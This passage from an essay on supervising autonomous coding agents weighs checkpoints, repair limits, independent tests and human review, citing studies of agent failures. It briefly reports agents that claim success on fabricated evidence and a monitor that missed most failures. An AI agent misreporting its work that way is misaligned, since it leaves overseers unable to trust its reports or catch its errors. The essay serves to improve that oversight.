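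If the agent writes its tests from the same false belief that caused the ten defects, those tests will miss all ten, however many it writes. A reviewer who knows the rule about absences and has an even chance of spotting each defect will miss all ten less than once in 1,000 times. After finding one, the reviewer can look for the others.

Real runs probably contain both kinds of defect. The false claims that Wang, Huang and colleagues found in agents' reasoning suggest that shared beliefs are common enough to matter. A check that catches half of the defects in separate small tasks may therefore catch a much smaller share in one long run.

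### When to let an agent run

Wide autonomy makes most sense when a reliable check already exists and the agent didn't write it. Anthropic reported in November that, during testing, the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a language that a program can check step by step. The agent can guess, repeat failed attempts or misunderstand the mathematics, because the checker will reject a proof that doesn't work. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly, but that is a small job compared with following 30 hours of work.

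Migrations like Stripe's have a similar advantage. The new code should usually do what the old code did, so the old program can supply the expected results.

Mistakes also matter less when they are easy to undo. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of current products that help with this, including saved checkpoints, isolated environments and a separate copy of the project for each agent. If an agent working in its own copy fails, the user can throw the copy away. Requiring a person to approve every edit in that copy would take a lot of attention and prevent very little harm.

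The far end of Osmani's scale is "management by exception", in which software feeds the agent a steady supply of tasks and a person steps in only when something fails. This depends on somebody noticing the failure. In the FeatureArc study, agents did not notice most of their earlier errors. Some agents report success on fabricated evidence, and Zhao and colleagues' monitor missed at least 71% of failures. Where tests are weak, many failures will go unreported, and nobody will step in.

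Finding a defect late also adds work. If a defect in the third of ten dependent changes is found immediately, the agent has to redo only that change, but if it is found after the tenth, the agent may have to redo eight.

Checkpoints are most clearly justified before actions that can't be undone. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents of all kinds and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these occurred at random, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, with many coding runs containing none.

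Because such actions are rare, requiring approval for them would interrupt an agent only about once in 125 actions on average. But the approver has to review some of the work behind the action. Someone who approves a program's release without looking at the tests has only given the agent permission to release it.

People currently supervise agents less closely on complex tasks, where mistakes are most likely. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

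### Comparing the safeguards

The four main safeguards catch different problems, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Safeguard | Evidence in its favour | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checks of assumptions | False premises caused 30.7% of decisive errors in 2025 models | A few extra commands | Assumptions that nobody thinks to check |
| Limits on repair attempts | Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12 | Some repairs that would have worked | Failures that the agent hasn't noticed |
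| Independent tests | A check on the agent's own tests raised one 2025 model's solve rate from 47.4% to 52.8% | Writing tests from the requirements | Poor style and unrequested changes |
| Human review | Maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed tests | Skilled people's time | Whatever the reviewer doesn't know or look at |

Early checks take the least effort, since many need only a single command. Nobody can check everything an agent assumes, so it makes sense to start with the assumptions that all later work depends on, such as the folder, the software version and the meaning of the main requirement.

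The evidence that these checks prevent failure is mostly indirect. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a link between reading before editing and success, but that may only be because better models do both more often. In another study, telling agents to reproduce a bug first didn't help much. The scaffold could do some of the checking instead, for example by showing the current folder after every command.

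A limit on repair attempts is hard to set using the medians alone. Stopping an agent after five steps would prevent up to half of the recoveries, but with a limit of 12, about half of the failed attempts would already have ended on their own. Starting afresh or asking the user at the limit would probably do more good than merely ending the run.

Independent tests protect better against false beliefs, as long as the expected answers don't come from the agent's own reading of the task. A second agent could write tests from the requirements without seeing the code, but if it uses the same model, it may misread the requirements in the same way. An example from the user is safer. If the user says that marks of 7 and 8 and one absence should average 5, code that leaves out absent students will fail the test.

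Human review can catch the widest range of problems, but its value depends on the reviewer. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, those that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, ended in verified success 4% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without the agent having written any code, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%. The novices who gave up seem to resemble the stoppers in the 1980s classroom studies.

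Claude judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The rating therefore depends somewhat on how the session went, which may exaggerate the difference.

Experts also have more to review, because each of their prompts produced about 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 for novices. A reviewer who can't read it all may benefit from starting with the expected answers in the agent's tests. These answers are usually much shorter than the code, and they can reveal a false belief that affects all of it.
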